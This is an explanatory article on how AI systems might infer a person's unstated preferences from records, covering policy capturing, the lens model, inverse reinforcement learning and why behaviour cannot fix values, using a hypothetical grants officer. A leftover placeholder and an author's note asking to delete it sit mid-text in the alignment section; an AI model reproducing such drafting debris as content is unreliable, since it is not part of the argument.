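# Learning a Person's Unstated Preferences from Their Records, and Measuring Whether an AI Reasons as That Person Does

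## What it means to learn a preference from a record

Preference learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out what people want from evidence about them. Sometimes the evidence is an answer to a direct question, but more often it is something a person left behind while doing something else, such as a decision at work, a corrected draft, an email, or an old survey form. Anything of this kind that bears on a person's preferences is a record. One question is whether an AI system can use records to learn preferences that the person never stated. Another is how to tell whether a system that gives the answers the person would have given also reasons as the person does.

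An early and radical answer came from the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. Knowing a person's choices would then mean knowing their preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proposal was highly influential at the time, but economists have largely not followed it. Computer scientists later took up a closely related problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a formal statement of what an agent values, and the agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Gabriel (2020) describes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, starts from the behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Large language models have since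 widened the range of usable evidence, because they can process a memo or an interview as easily as a table of choices.

### Stated, implicit and tacit preferences

A stated preference is what a person says they want, or the criteria they say they use. An implicit preference is one that the person has not stated but that shows in what they do or write. A tacit preference is an implicit preference that the person could not fully put into words even if asked. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI assistants that adapt to their users, distinguishes stated from implicit preferences in much the same way, and notes that stated preferences are often highly informative but sparse.

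Most implicit preferences are ordinary wishes that people don't think to state. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover. The traveller wanted to avoid this but didn't think to say so, though a single question would have revealed the preference. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) suggests one reason people leave so much out, which is that they forget preferences their surroundings already satisfy. For example, people don't usually tell a new cleaner to leave the furniture in the room.

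Tacit preferences are harder to define. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, use the qualities that might make an academic paper well cited as an example. A program can check whether the experiments reproduce. A reader can follow a written instruction to check whether the paper compares its method with appropriate alternatives. Spangher, Huang and colleagues place elegant presentation beyond both kinds of check, among the qualities that a model may have to learn from examples. (They study taste shared by a whole field, not individual taste.) But whether something is tacit in this sense depends on the person. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes language models that draw tacit knowledge out of experts' decisions and write it down as steps for novices to follow. If that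 works, a model may be able to put into words what an expert cannot.

A hypothetical grants officer at a charitable foundation has decided 200 applications and funded 60. When asked how she decides, she says she judges need and track record, so those are her stated preferences. She also favours clear writing without knowing it, which makes that preference implicit. When two applications are alike in need and track record, she funds the better written one more often. Whether the preference is also tacit depends on how well she can describe it once a colleague points it out. She might immediately name what she responds to, such as short sentences and a budget she can follow, or she might be able to say only that some applications hang together and others don't.

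### Three goals that are easy to confuse

Suppose the foundation wants an AI system to do the first reading of the next round. The foundation could have any of three goals, and achieving one would not guarantee the others.

It might want to predict her next decision, which requires only getting the answer right, by any method. A program that rejected every application would agree with her on 140 of the 200 past ones, or 70%, without using any information about need. A better program could predict well from an application's length, if length correlates with whatever influences her decisions.

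The goal might instead be to recover the criteria behind her decisions, meaning which cues (observable features of an application) influence her and how strongly. A model can predict her decisions correctly and still be wrong about these criteria. If the established charities in her pile are also the ones that write well, a model that relies wholly on track record and one that relies partly on prose will agree about most of the pile, but they will disagree about a new charity with a clearly written application.

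Ellis and Huang had 267 people choose between pairs of lotteries. They gave a language model 13 of each person's choices, and it correctly predicted 74% of the choices people made in 13 new pairs. A standard economic model of risk aversion, fitted to the same earlier choices, correctly predicted 75%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet the two models made the same prediction only 80% of the time, so they cannot both be a correct account of how these people choose.

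Finally, the foundation might want what the officer would endorse on reflection. If she were shown that she rewards clear writing, she could disown the habit, because good prose often means only that an applicant could afford a professional bid writer. She could also endorse it, because a plan that someone explains clearly is often one they have thought through. A perfect list of her present criteria would not settle which she would do, and a perfect predictor of her decisions would keep favoring clear writing in every future round whether or not she endorsed the habit.

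Gabriel separates several targets that an AI system might serve, including a person's instructions, their revealed preferences (what their behaviour shows) and their informed preferences (what they would want if they were rational and informed). He argues that getting from revealed to informed preferences requires applying a corrective filter to the behaviour, so the exercise is no longer purely empirical. He still has good reasons for wanting the filter, because people choose things that harm them through ignorance or addiction, and people who have had little may come to want little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the smaller example of a person clicking on a link when the click neither benefits them nor reflects their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. If so, preferences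 are useful evidence of these but a poor final target.

### What each kind of record can and cannot show

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proposes treating very different kinds of evidence as choices, often unwitting, from a set of alternatives. Even the state of a room can count as evidence of a choice. If a robot could reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet, and the carpet is pristine, the robot can infer that people have been avoiding the carpet and that it should too. The approach is attractive, but it depends on knowing what the alternatives were, and records differ a good deal in how well they preserve them.

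Much research starts from past decisions because they show what a person does when something is at stake. But they don't show what the person would do with options nobody offered. If no applicant ever asked the officer for general running costs, her 200 decisions contain no direct evidence of whether she would fund them. Gabriel points out that behaviour is reliable evidence only about choices people have faced, so it is a weak guide to emergencies, where a mistake may matter most.

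A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) reports a simulation in which a human considers only routes that end at a square marked as the goal, because people take "goal" to mean "end". The robot treats the goal as one feature among several and also considers routes that end elsewhere, so it compares the human's choice with an alternative the human never considered. The officer's files could mislead in the same way. The foundation's lawyers may have removed thirty applications before she saw them, or the money may have run out in March. A model that counts all of these applications as her rejections will mistake the lawyers' decisions or the budget limit for her preferences.

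People write documents with an audience in mind. When the officer defends a grant to her trustees, she gives reasons she expects them to accept, such as need and track record, so the memo is decent evidence of what she thinks she can justify. Edits are better evidence in one respect, because they show both the wording she rejected and the wording she chose. But they seldom show why she made the change, and a passage she left alone may be one she approved or one she never read.

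Messages tend to be candid and tied to the moment. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *HyperHarness* that a user's raw log mixes enduring preferences with temporary intentions and things the user merely came across. An email from the officer asking for youth projects may reflect a lasting interest in young people, or just the need to prepare for a trustees' meeting the next morning.

Interviews can cover cases that have never come up, unlike past decisions, but they capture only what a person is able to say. Surveys make people comparable by asking everyone the same questions, but they leave no room for a criterion the designer did not think of. For example, an officer filling in a form that asks about the importance of need, track record and budget has nowhere to mention prose.

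Ellis and Huang also asked their subjects to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them, while looking at their own earlier choices. The agent matched 65% of the subjects' new choices with no information about the person, 71% with the written instructions, and 74% with the earlier choices. When the language model Claude wrote the instructions from the same choices, the agent matched 73%. So written instructions could convey nearly all the useful information in the choices, but the subjects had trouble putting it into words. The gap between the subjects' instructions and their earlier choices was only three points, though a choice between two lotteries is much simpler than a grant application.

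### Giving the record to a model, and testing the result

Developers usually give a language model a record in one of three ways. They can put the record in the prompt, the text the model takes as input, either whole or as excerpts found by a search. They can have a person or a model summarise the record as written rules or a profile, and put that in the prompt instead. Or they can train the model further on the record, which changes the model's internal parameters, so the prompt doesn't need to include anything about the person.

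Spangher and colleagues point out that a summary cannot contain more information about a person than the record it came from. A model may still make better use of the summary. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VIBE-Bench* with invented users and chat histories, and the best way to use the record seems to depend on the task. In one task, the model had to pick a way of coping with distress that suited the user's personality. Averaged over six models, accuracy was 21% with no history, 18% with the whole history in the prompt, 24% with a summarised profile and 18% with further training. In another task, judging whether a user's job fitted their interests, accuracy was 84% with further training and 62% with the profile.

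To test any of these, researchers use held-out decisions, which are real decisions by the person that they hide from the model and then compare with its predictions. The foundation could give a model 160 of the officer's decisions and keep back 40. In the lottery experiment, the second set of 13 choices served this purpose. Ellis and Huang did not tell subjects that those choices would be used as the test, so that nobody would choose merely to agree with their own written instructions. Even a perfect model should not be expected to score 100%, because people do not always agree with their own earlier answers; the rate at which they do is the retest ceiling. Held-out decisions test prediction directly, but they provide only indirect evidence about the person's criteria and almost none about what the person would endorse.

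### Why the question matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to what people want or value. Unstated preferences have always been part of the difficulty. Shah and colleagues point out that a reinforcement learning agent optimizes only for what its designers include in the reward function, so they have to specify both what it should do and the much larger set of things it should not do.

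The matter has become more pressing now that people hand over whole tasks. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, explains the change by way of an email: a chatbot drafts it, while an agent finds the information, writes the message and sends it. MK_PLACEHOLDER

(The bare marker just above is my slip and should be deleted; the paragraph continues here.)

In *Your AI agent will run your errands*, MK describes AI agents that read their users' email and shop for them. Each errand involves preferences that nobody wrote down, such as whom to copy on an email or what not to buy, however cheap it is.

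*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, asks the model to attend to "background desiderata", the standards a user might not mention even when asked to spell out their goals, such as keeping a program in its current language. It also warns the model against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. These two requests are in tension when the record contains little evidence of the user's preferences.

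People also can't always tell whether a delegate has understood them. Ellis and Huang let subjects choose between an agent that had seen their choices and one that had their instructions to act for them. Among subjects for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked that agent, which is not statistically better than chance.

Researchers disagree about how far a person's preferences can be learned from records. Some hold that enough decisions reveal the criteria behind them. Others reply that behaviour alone cannot establish what a person values, because different values combined with different biases can produce the same choices. A third view is that part of a preference cannot be put into words. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defends a fourth view, that there is often no settled preference to find because people construct their preferences in the interactions that are supposed to reveal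 them. Researchers who hold these views disagree about what a score on held-out decisions proves, whether a personal record adds anything to facts such as age and income, and whether people's stated criteria match what they reward. They also disagree about whether language models find unstated preferences and apply them correctly, and whether an AI that makes the same decisions as a person reasons as that person does.

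## The case that enough decisions reveal the criteria

The optimistic view is that anyone with enough of a person's decisions can work out the criteria behind them. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, suggested in 1923 using linear models to analyse what was on the minds of corn judges. From the 1950s psychologists applied the same idea to clinicians, and the method became known as policy capturing. A person's "policy" is the set of cue weights that best reproduces their judgments.

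### From decisions to cue weights

An analyst starts by listing the cues that might matter and coding every case on each of them. For the grants officer, the analyst might rate all 200 applications from 1 to 5 on need, track record and clarity of writing. The analyst then looks for the weights that best connect these ratings to her decisions. Her decisions are yes or no, which would normally call for logistic regression, a method that estimates the odds of a yes. The arithmetic is easier to follow if she also gives each application a score out of 100 and funds anything that gets 70 or more. Ordinary linear regression then finds the weights that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the ones she gave, by minimising the sum of the squared errors. Suppose the result is:

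predicted score = 10 + 8 × need + 5 × track record + 3 × clarity

The numbers 8, 5 and 3 are her cue weights, and they are comparable because the three ratings share a scale. Suppose two applications both rate 4 for need and 3 for track record. If one rates 2 for clarity and the other rates 5, their predicted scores are 63 and 72, and she will probably reject the first and fund the second. If she used only her stated criteria, the weight on clarity would be close to zero, so the 3 reflects her unstated liking for clear writing. People often describe their own weights badly, so a method that doesn't have to ask them is appealing.

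None of this requires her to do sums in her head. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, used "mental process" to mean only a mathematical relationship that accounts for the regularities in someone's responses. He called the regression equation a paramorphic representation because it can simulate a judgment without copying the steps that led to it. The claim is therefore about which cues affect her decisions and how much.

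### The lens model

Policy capturing describes someone's judgments, but it doesn't show whether the judgments are any good. For that, psychologists use a picture from Egon Brunswik, who compared the cues to a lens between a person and the thing they are trying to judge. On one side is the outcome, such as whether a project will have met its aims two years later. On the other side is the officer's score. The analyst runs two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the score, and the lens model equation connects them:

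r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

Every term except the square roots is a correlation, which is 1 when two things rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between the person's judgments and the outcome.
- R_e is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the outcome and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it.
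- R_s is consistency, the correlation between the person's judgments and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts those judgments.
- G is matching, the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is close to 1 when the person's weights lead to much the same ranking as the best weights for predicting the outcome.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is above zero when the person picks up something useful that neither weighted sum includes, such as a cue that nobody coded or a telling combination of cues.

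The square roots measure how much of the outcome and of the judgments is left unexplained.

Someone who only wants to learn the officer's preferences needs her weights and R_s, but not the outcome. "Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for R_s, because it falls both when she is erratic and when she steadily uses a cue that isn't on the analyst's list. To tell these apart, the analyst has to show her some applications twice and see how closely her judgments agree. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reviewed ten years of research and reported that for many common clinical decisions, a simple linear regression predicts a judge about as well as the judge's retest reliability allows. This is probably the best direct evidence that enough decisions reveal the criteria, since it leaves little regularity for a more complicated model to find.

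### Why a model of a person can beat the person

Goldberg's own study used the records of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Roughly half had been diagnosed as psychotic and the rest as neurotic. Each patient had 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used these scores to rate each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a regression to each clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then compared the clinicians' ratings and the regressions' predictions with the diagnoses.

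The typical clinician's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions correlated .31. The difference is small, but 86% of the models were more accurate than the clinician they were built from. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the other nine tenths, so that no case was used for both, the model was still more accurate than the clinician 72% of the time.

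A model built only from a clinician's ratings contains no knowledge of psychosis that the clinician lacked, but it is more consistent. Goldberg lists boredom, fatigue and illness among the reasons a clinician may rate the same profile differently on different occasions, and the Brunswik Society (2025) notes in its account of the lens model that people often judge identical cues differently. The regression averages out these inconsistencies and keeps the clinician's usual way of weighing the cues.

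For the typical clinician, the values in the lens equation were .68 for G, .46 for R_e, .77 for R_s and .08 for C. The first part of the equation gives .68 × .46 × .77, or about .24, and the second part adds about .05 for whatever the clinician knew that the weighted sums missed. Replacing the clinician with the model raises R_s to 1 and removes the second part, which leaves .68 × .46, or about .31. The model therefore gains about .07 in accuracy from perfect consistency and loses about .05 by leaving out that knowledge.

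Another of Goldberg's results supports this explanation. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians should also cancel their slips, and the average rating did better than the typical model, with a correlation of .35. Modelling this average did not improve accuracy further, because there was little inconsistency left to remove, and the correlation fell slightly to .33.

Later reviews found the same advantage across many more tasks. The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covers 259 task settings from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. The published version (2008) covers 249 settings. In the working paper, people's judgments correlated .55 with the outcome on average, and models of those people correlated an estimated .64. Average consistency was .80. The .64 estimate comes from multiplying G by R_e, and Karelaia and Hogarth caution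 that only a test on new cases can properly establish how accurate such models are.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded studies in which people received feedback or a chance to learn, since people making real decisions seldom get either. That left 35 studies with 52 tasks. The models outperformed the people in 42 of the tasks, by .07 on average. The advantage was .12 over novices but only .03 over experts, who are usually the people whose judgment is worth capturing. This difference may not be reliable, though. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a slightly smaller set of tasks for measurement error and similar problems, the overall advantage rose to .23 and was a little larger over experts than over novices.

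The grants officer's policy can be better than her individual decisions. If she turned down a good application because she read it late on a Friday, a model of her policy would probably have scored it high enough to fund. A test against her held-out decisions would count that as the model's mistake.

### A good fit with the wrong weights

The models' success does not by itself show that they have found the judges' real criteria. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested how well models would predict with weights that had nothing to do with the judges. For each of five prediction tasks, including Goldberg's, they generated 10,000 models with random weights. They fixed only the direction of each cue in advance, so that a better test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried weighting every cue equally. The numbers below are average correlations with the true outcome.

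| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Value of ellipses under an invented formula | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

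Random weights did about as well as the weights captured from the judges, and equal weights did better in every task. A model could beat the judges just by using the right cues in the right direction, so the fact that the models beat them is little evidence that the captured weights were right.

These figures concern predicting outcomes, while someone learning preferences wants to predict the person, but the mathematical reason behind them applies to both. Different weighted sums of the same cues tend to produce similar scores. In Dawes's example, X and Y are uncorrelated cues, yet the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate .80. If the officer cares twice as much about need as about track record, a model that reverses those weights will still rank the applications in roughly her order.

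Correlated cues make the two sums even harder to tell apart. If X and Y correlate .50, the correlation between the sums rises from .80 to .93. The officer's case has this problem because the established charities also write well.

Correlated cues can also produce weights that falsely suggest a preference. In Hoffman's example, one cue correlates .40 with the judgments, a second has no correlation with them, and the two cues correlate .71 with each other. Regression gives the first cue a weight of .80 and the second a weight of −.57. If the cues were track record and length, an analyst might conclude that the officer dislikes long applications. Hoffman points out that the negative weight would appear even if the judge had never seen the second cue. His remedy was a "relative weight", which is the regression weight multiplied by the cue's own correlation with the judgments and divided by the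 share of variation explained. In his example the relative weights are 1 and 0, as they should be.

The defenders can fairly answer that overall fit was never the right test of a weight. Regression also gives each weight a standard error, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be off. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment*, sets out what it depends on, and the usual formula is:

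standard error = (sd_Y / sd_X) · √[(1 − R²_Y) / ((1 − R²_X)(m − k − 1))]

Here sd_Y and sd_X are the standard deviations of the judgments and of the cue, m is the number of cases, and k is the number of cues. R²_Y is the share of the variation in the judgments that the regression explains, and R²_X is the share of the variation in this cue that the other cues explain. More cases shrink the error and eventually make it possible to distinguish even two models that fit almost equally well, so "enough" decisions in this argument has to mean enough to tell such models apart.

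The term 1 − R²_X becomes a problem when the cues are correlated. If need and track record together explain 81% of the variation in clarity, the analyst needs about five times as many decisions to estimate the weight on clarity with the same precision as if the cues were unrelated. If two cues always rise and fall together, the analyst can't estimate their weights separately from any number of decisions.

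### Varying the cues on purpose

The better reply is to construct cases instead of relying on whichever ones turn up. The foundation could write fictional applications in which need, track record and clarity vary independently, so that a weak charity is as likely as a strong one to write well. Or it could rewrite an application in clumsy prose without changing the facts. If she regularly scores the versions differently, the writing is the reason, because nothing else has changed.

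In a study by Ruth Phelps and James Shanteau, which Beckstead reanalyses, seven expert livestock judges rated the breeding quality of young female pigs. When they worked from 128 written descriptions in which 11 cues varied independently, significance tests detected an average of 10.1 cues per judge. When they worked from photographs, the average was 0.9. Phelps and Shanteau attributed the drop to correlations between the features of real pigs. Beckstead thinks the small number of cases is a likely cause, since there were only eight photographs, each rated twice. For four of the seven judges, the typical cue was more strongly related to the ratings of the photographs than to the ratings of the descriptions. The judges seem to have used the cues in both experiments, but 16 ratings were too few for the tests to detect it. An analyst who finds no significant weight on clarity after a handful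 of decisions should therefore not conclude that the officer is indifferent to clear writing.

Designed cases can also reveal criteria that a simple sum leaves out. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) studied two stockbrokers who rated the growth potential of stocks on 11 factors. He used analysis of variance to test whether the effect of one factor depended on the level of another, and found substantial dependence of this kind in both brokers' ratings. The officer might care about a clear budget only when the grant is large. Her policy would then need an extra term for the combination, and the analyst would need cases in which budget clarity and grant size vary independently.

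It is less certain that weights from designed cases carry over to ordinary work. Karelaia and Hogarth found that most laboratory settings had no correlation between cues, while every field setting had some. They add that people facing correlated cues may use different combinations on different occasions, which a single set of weights won't capture. For example, the officer may rely on a charity's reputation when its accounts are missing. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) reports more reassuring results from 14 people, whose policies were captured under three different patterns of correlation between the cues. Standardised weights, which depend on how much each cue varies in the sample, changed with the pattern. Raw weights, which give the change in the rating for each extra point on a cue, did not change significantly. Because the sample was small, this is stronger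 evidence against large shifts than against small ones.

A more practical test is whether captured weights predict what people do later. In *Comparing the Efficacy of Policy-Capturing Weights and Direct Estimates*, researchers captured some participants' preferences among 14 job features from their decisions and asked others to rate the features' importance directly. Three weeks later, all the participants chose among hypothetical job offers. Captured weights predicted these choices better than direct ratings when the researchers assumed that a strong point could not make up for a weak one, but not under every assumption about how people choose. The analyst therefore needed to know how people combined the weights, as well as the weights themselves.

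### Leaving the choice of cues to a language model

All of this assumes that the model includes the right cues. Dawes acknowledged that a linear model cannot choose its own cues, and he thought human expertise lay in choosing them. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity of the disease. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression that combined the coded features did.

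An incomplete list is a serious problem for anyone trying to recover criteria. If the analyst never codes clarity, the regression will assign some of its influence to track record. Designed cases will not help, because nobody will think to vary how clear the prose is. Researchers' lists seem to have often been incomplete. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged .13 in tasks where people had to find or assess the cues themselves, against .03 where researchers gave them the values. They take this to mean that people were using information the researchers had left out.

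The optimistic claim today is that language models remove this bottleneck. A model can read all 200 applications, along with the officer's notes and emails, and propose features that separate the ones she funded from the ones she refused. It can then code every application on each feature, which would take a person weeks. Or it can predict her next decision directly from the record without estimating weights, as digital twins do. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, Claude was able to put people's choices into words. But that is easier than finding out that a grants officer responds to budgets she can follow, because the relevant cues in a lottery are the prizes and their probabilities, which everyone is shown.

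Having a language model suggest cues reduces the risk of missing one, but a longer list also requires more decisions. According to Dawes, regression weights need 15 to 20 cases per cue to predict new cases better than equal weights do. By that rule, the officer's 200 decisions can support a list of 10 to 13 cues. A language model could easily suggest 100, which would require 1,500 to 2,000 decisions. Many of its suggestions would also overlap. "Clear prose", "logical structure" and "easy-to-follow budget" will tend to appear in the same applications, which makes their effects harder to separate.

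The language model could also write the designed cases. It could rewrite a real application in plainer prose, or rearrange the budget and leave the rest alone, and the officer could score the new versions. This would make policy capturing far more practical than when researchers had to write every case by hand. But it would also weaken the claim that a record is enough, since the officer would have to judge new cases chosen to fill the gaps in her past decisions.

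## The case that behaviour alone cannot fix a person's values

Suppose an analyst captures the grants officer's policy perfectly and finds that she always rejects new organisations. The cue weight is correct, but it doesn't explain why she rejects them. She may think new organisations are less worth funding, or she may value them highly but overestimate the chance that they will fail. An AI system that served her values would keep rejecting new organisations in the first case and start funding them in the second. On the pessimistic view, no number of decisions can settle which explanation is right.

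### From behaviour to a reward function

The argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. Economists use a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommended routes were 16 to 24% better by the project's measure of quality.

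Any such method needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people turn rewards into actions. The strictest assumption is that people always choose the best action. A more forgiving and very common one, called Boltzmann rationality, is that they choose better actions more often:

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s, b))

P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s. Q(s, a) is the total reward they can expect if they take that action and then act as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The sum runs over every action b open to them. The number β sets how reliably they choose well. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best action. If funding an application is worth 1 more to the officer than rejecting it, she funds it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is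 3. The analyst looks for the rewards that make her actual decisions most probable.

Several reward functions usually fit the person's behaviour equally well, even when the behavioural model is right. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, does not change which action is best. Watching the person in more varied situations can remove much of the rest. The pessimists' argument concerns an ambiguity that remains however many situations the analyst sees.

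### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the analyst doesn't know the behavioural model. They describe a person using three objects. The policy π gives the person's action in each situation. The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner p is the rule, including any biases, that turns a reward function into a policy, so that π = p(R). The analyst sees only π and must infer both p and R from it.

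Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows the whole policy, which in the officer's case means knowing what she would decide on any possible application. They prove that even then, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p_π be the planner that returns the policy π whatever reward function it is given. Then p_π(R) = π for every reward function R, so the policy does not rule out any reward function.

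Everyone believes that what people want affects how they act, but the analyst assumes this about people rather than learning it from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's point that no description of what is can establish what ought to be without a further assumption.

They also apply this to an AI system that has to act on someone's behalf. The regret of a policy is the difference between the reward it earns and the most that any policy could have earned. Whatever the system does, its regret will be at least half of the largest regret possible under some reward function it can't rule out.

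The officer's case shows that the problem doesn't depend on absurd planners. Suppose that 20 of her 200 applications came from new organisations, that she rejected them all, and that projects like these really succeed 70% of the time. Rejecting an application is worth 0 to her. Two explanations of her record are:

| | She dislikes new organisations | She is too cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her if the project succeeds | 2 | 10 |
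| Value to her if it fails | −10 | −10 |
| Chance of success she assumes | 70% | 40% |
| Value of funding, as she works it out | −1.6 | −2 |
| Her decision | Reject | Reject |
| Value of funding, at the true chance | −1.6 | +4 |

If she dislikes new organisations, she has a sound planner and a reward function that gives them little credit. If she is too cautious, her reward function favours them and her planner distorts the odds. Both explanations produce the same 20 rejections, and would produce the same 2,000. (Both also assume that she has a settled view of new organisations to discover, which some researchers doubt.)

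### Why simpler explanations do not win

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then construct three explanations that nobody would accept but that are about as short as any explanation can be:

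- **(p_π, 0).** The reward function is zero everywhere and the planner ignores it. The person wants nothing and acts as they do anyway.
- **(p_g, R_π).** The reward function R_π gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The planner p_g is greedy, meaning that it picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
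- **(−p_g, −R_π).** The reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The person does the wrong thing every time.

The last pair yields π because Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs cancel, so −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

All three explanations are close to the shortest possible. Running a planner on its reward function reproduces the policy they explain, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each of the three is that program plus a few extra lines. The number of extra lines depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. But the result holds for any language that can express simple operations, such as finding a maximum or changing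 a sign, in a few symbols.

The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to include where the person goes wrong and by how much. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to give the strength of this bias for each person and account for why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is longer, but they label this a conjecture.

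Another of the paper's results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If p and R fit the policy, then −p and −R fit it too, and adding two minus signs makes the explanation barely longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what the officer wants from its exact opposite.

Other ways of measuring simplicity don't seem to do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the three bad explanations close to the minimum complexity, at least if planners can read the code of a reward function. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't exclude them, because each explanation has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other bad explanations could divide the complexity in any required proportion.

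### When the assumed planner is wrong

In practice, researchers avoid this problem by assuming a planner, so it matters how much harm a wrong assumption does. Suppose the officer is too cautious and the analyst assumes Boltzmann rationality. If funding a new organisation were worth 1 more to her than rejecting it, and β were 1, the chance of her rejecting 20 in a row would be about four in a trillion. After seeing 20 rejections, the analyst would therefore conclude that she dislikes new organisations. The Boltzmann formula allows only for random mistakes, so the analyst would interpret a mistake she makes every time as a preference.

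Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how much error the usual behavioural models can tolerate. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer a reward function that correctly identifies the best behaviour, as long as the person's most frequent action in every situation is the best one. The officer fails this condition if she is too cautious. The model that assumes people always choose the best action tolerates no error. No standard model guarantees the right answer if the analyst is wrong about how heavily the person discounts the future or about what the person's actions lead to.

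Those results require the inferred reward function to be exactly right about which behaviour is best, so they leave open whether a small error in the behavioural model might cause only a small error in the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between the inferred and true reward functions, and concludes that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

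*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) contains both a worse result and a better one. The worse result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of recorded actions and any behavioural model, Hong and colleagues can construct a person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as they like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. However, this person has to deviate from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

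Hong and colleagues get a better result under certain conditions, where the expected squared error in the reward is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the behavioural model. Improving the model then lowers the limit on the reward error. The main condition, log-concavity, roughly means that once a person has begun to favour an option, making it more rewarding never makes them less likely to choose it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some simple navigation problems violate this condition.

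Hong and colleagues also tested this on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the assumed planner from a near-perfect pilot to one that imitated the players, the error in the inferred position fell steadily. Small errors in the planner never caused a large error in the inferred reward.

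This is encouraging, but the researchers could check the answer because they knew where the pad was, whereas nobody can check an inferred reward function against the officer's true values in the same way. Skalse and Abate also object to the theory behind the better result. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. They also measure error by a distance that can be small even when two reward functions rank behaviours in opposite orders.

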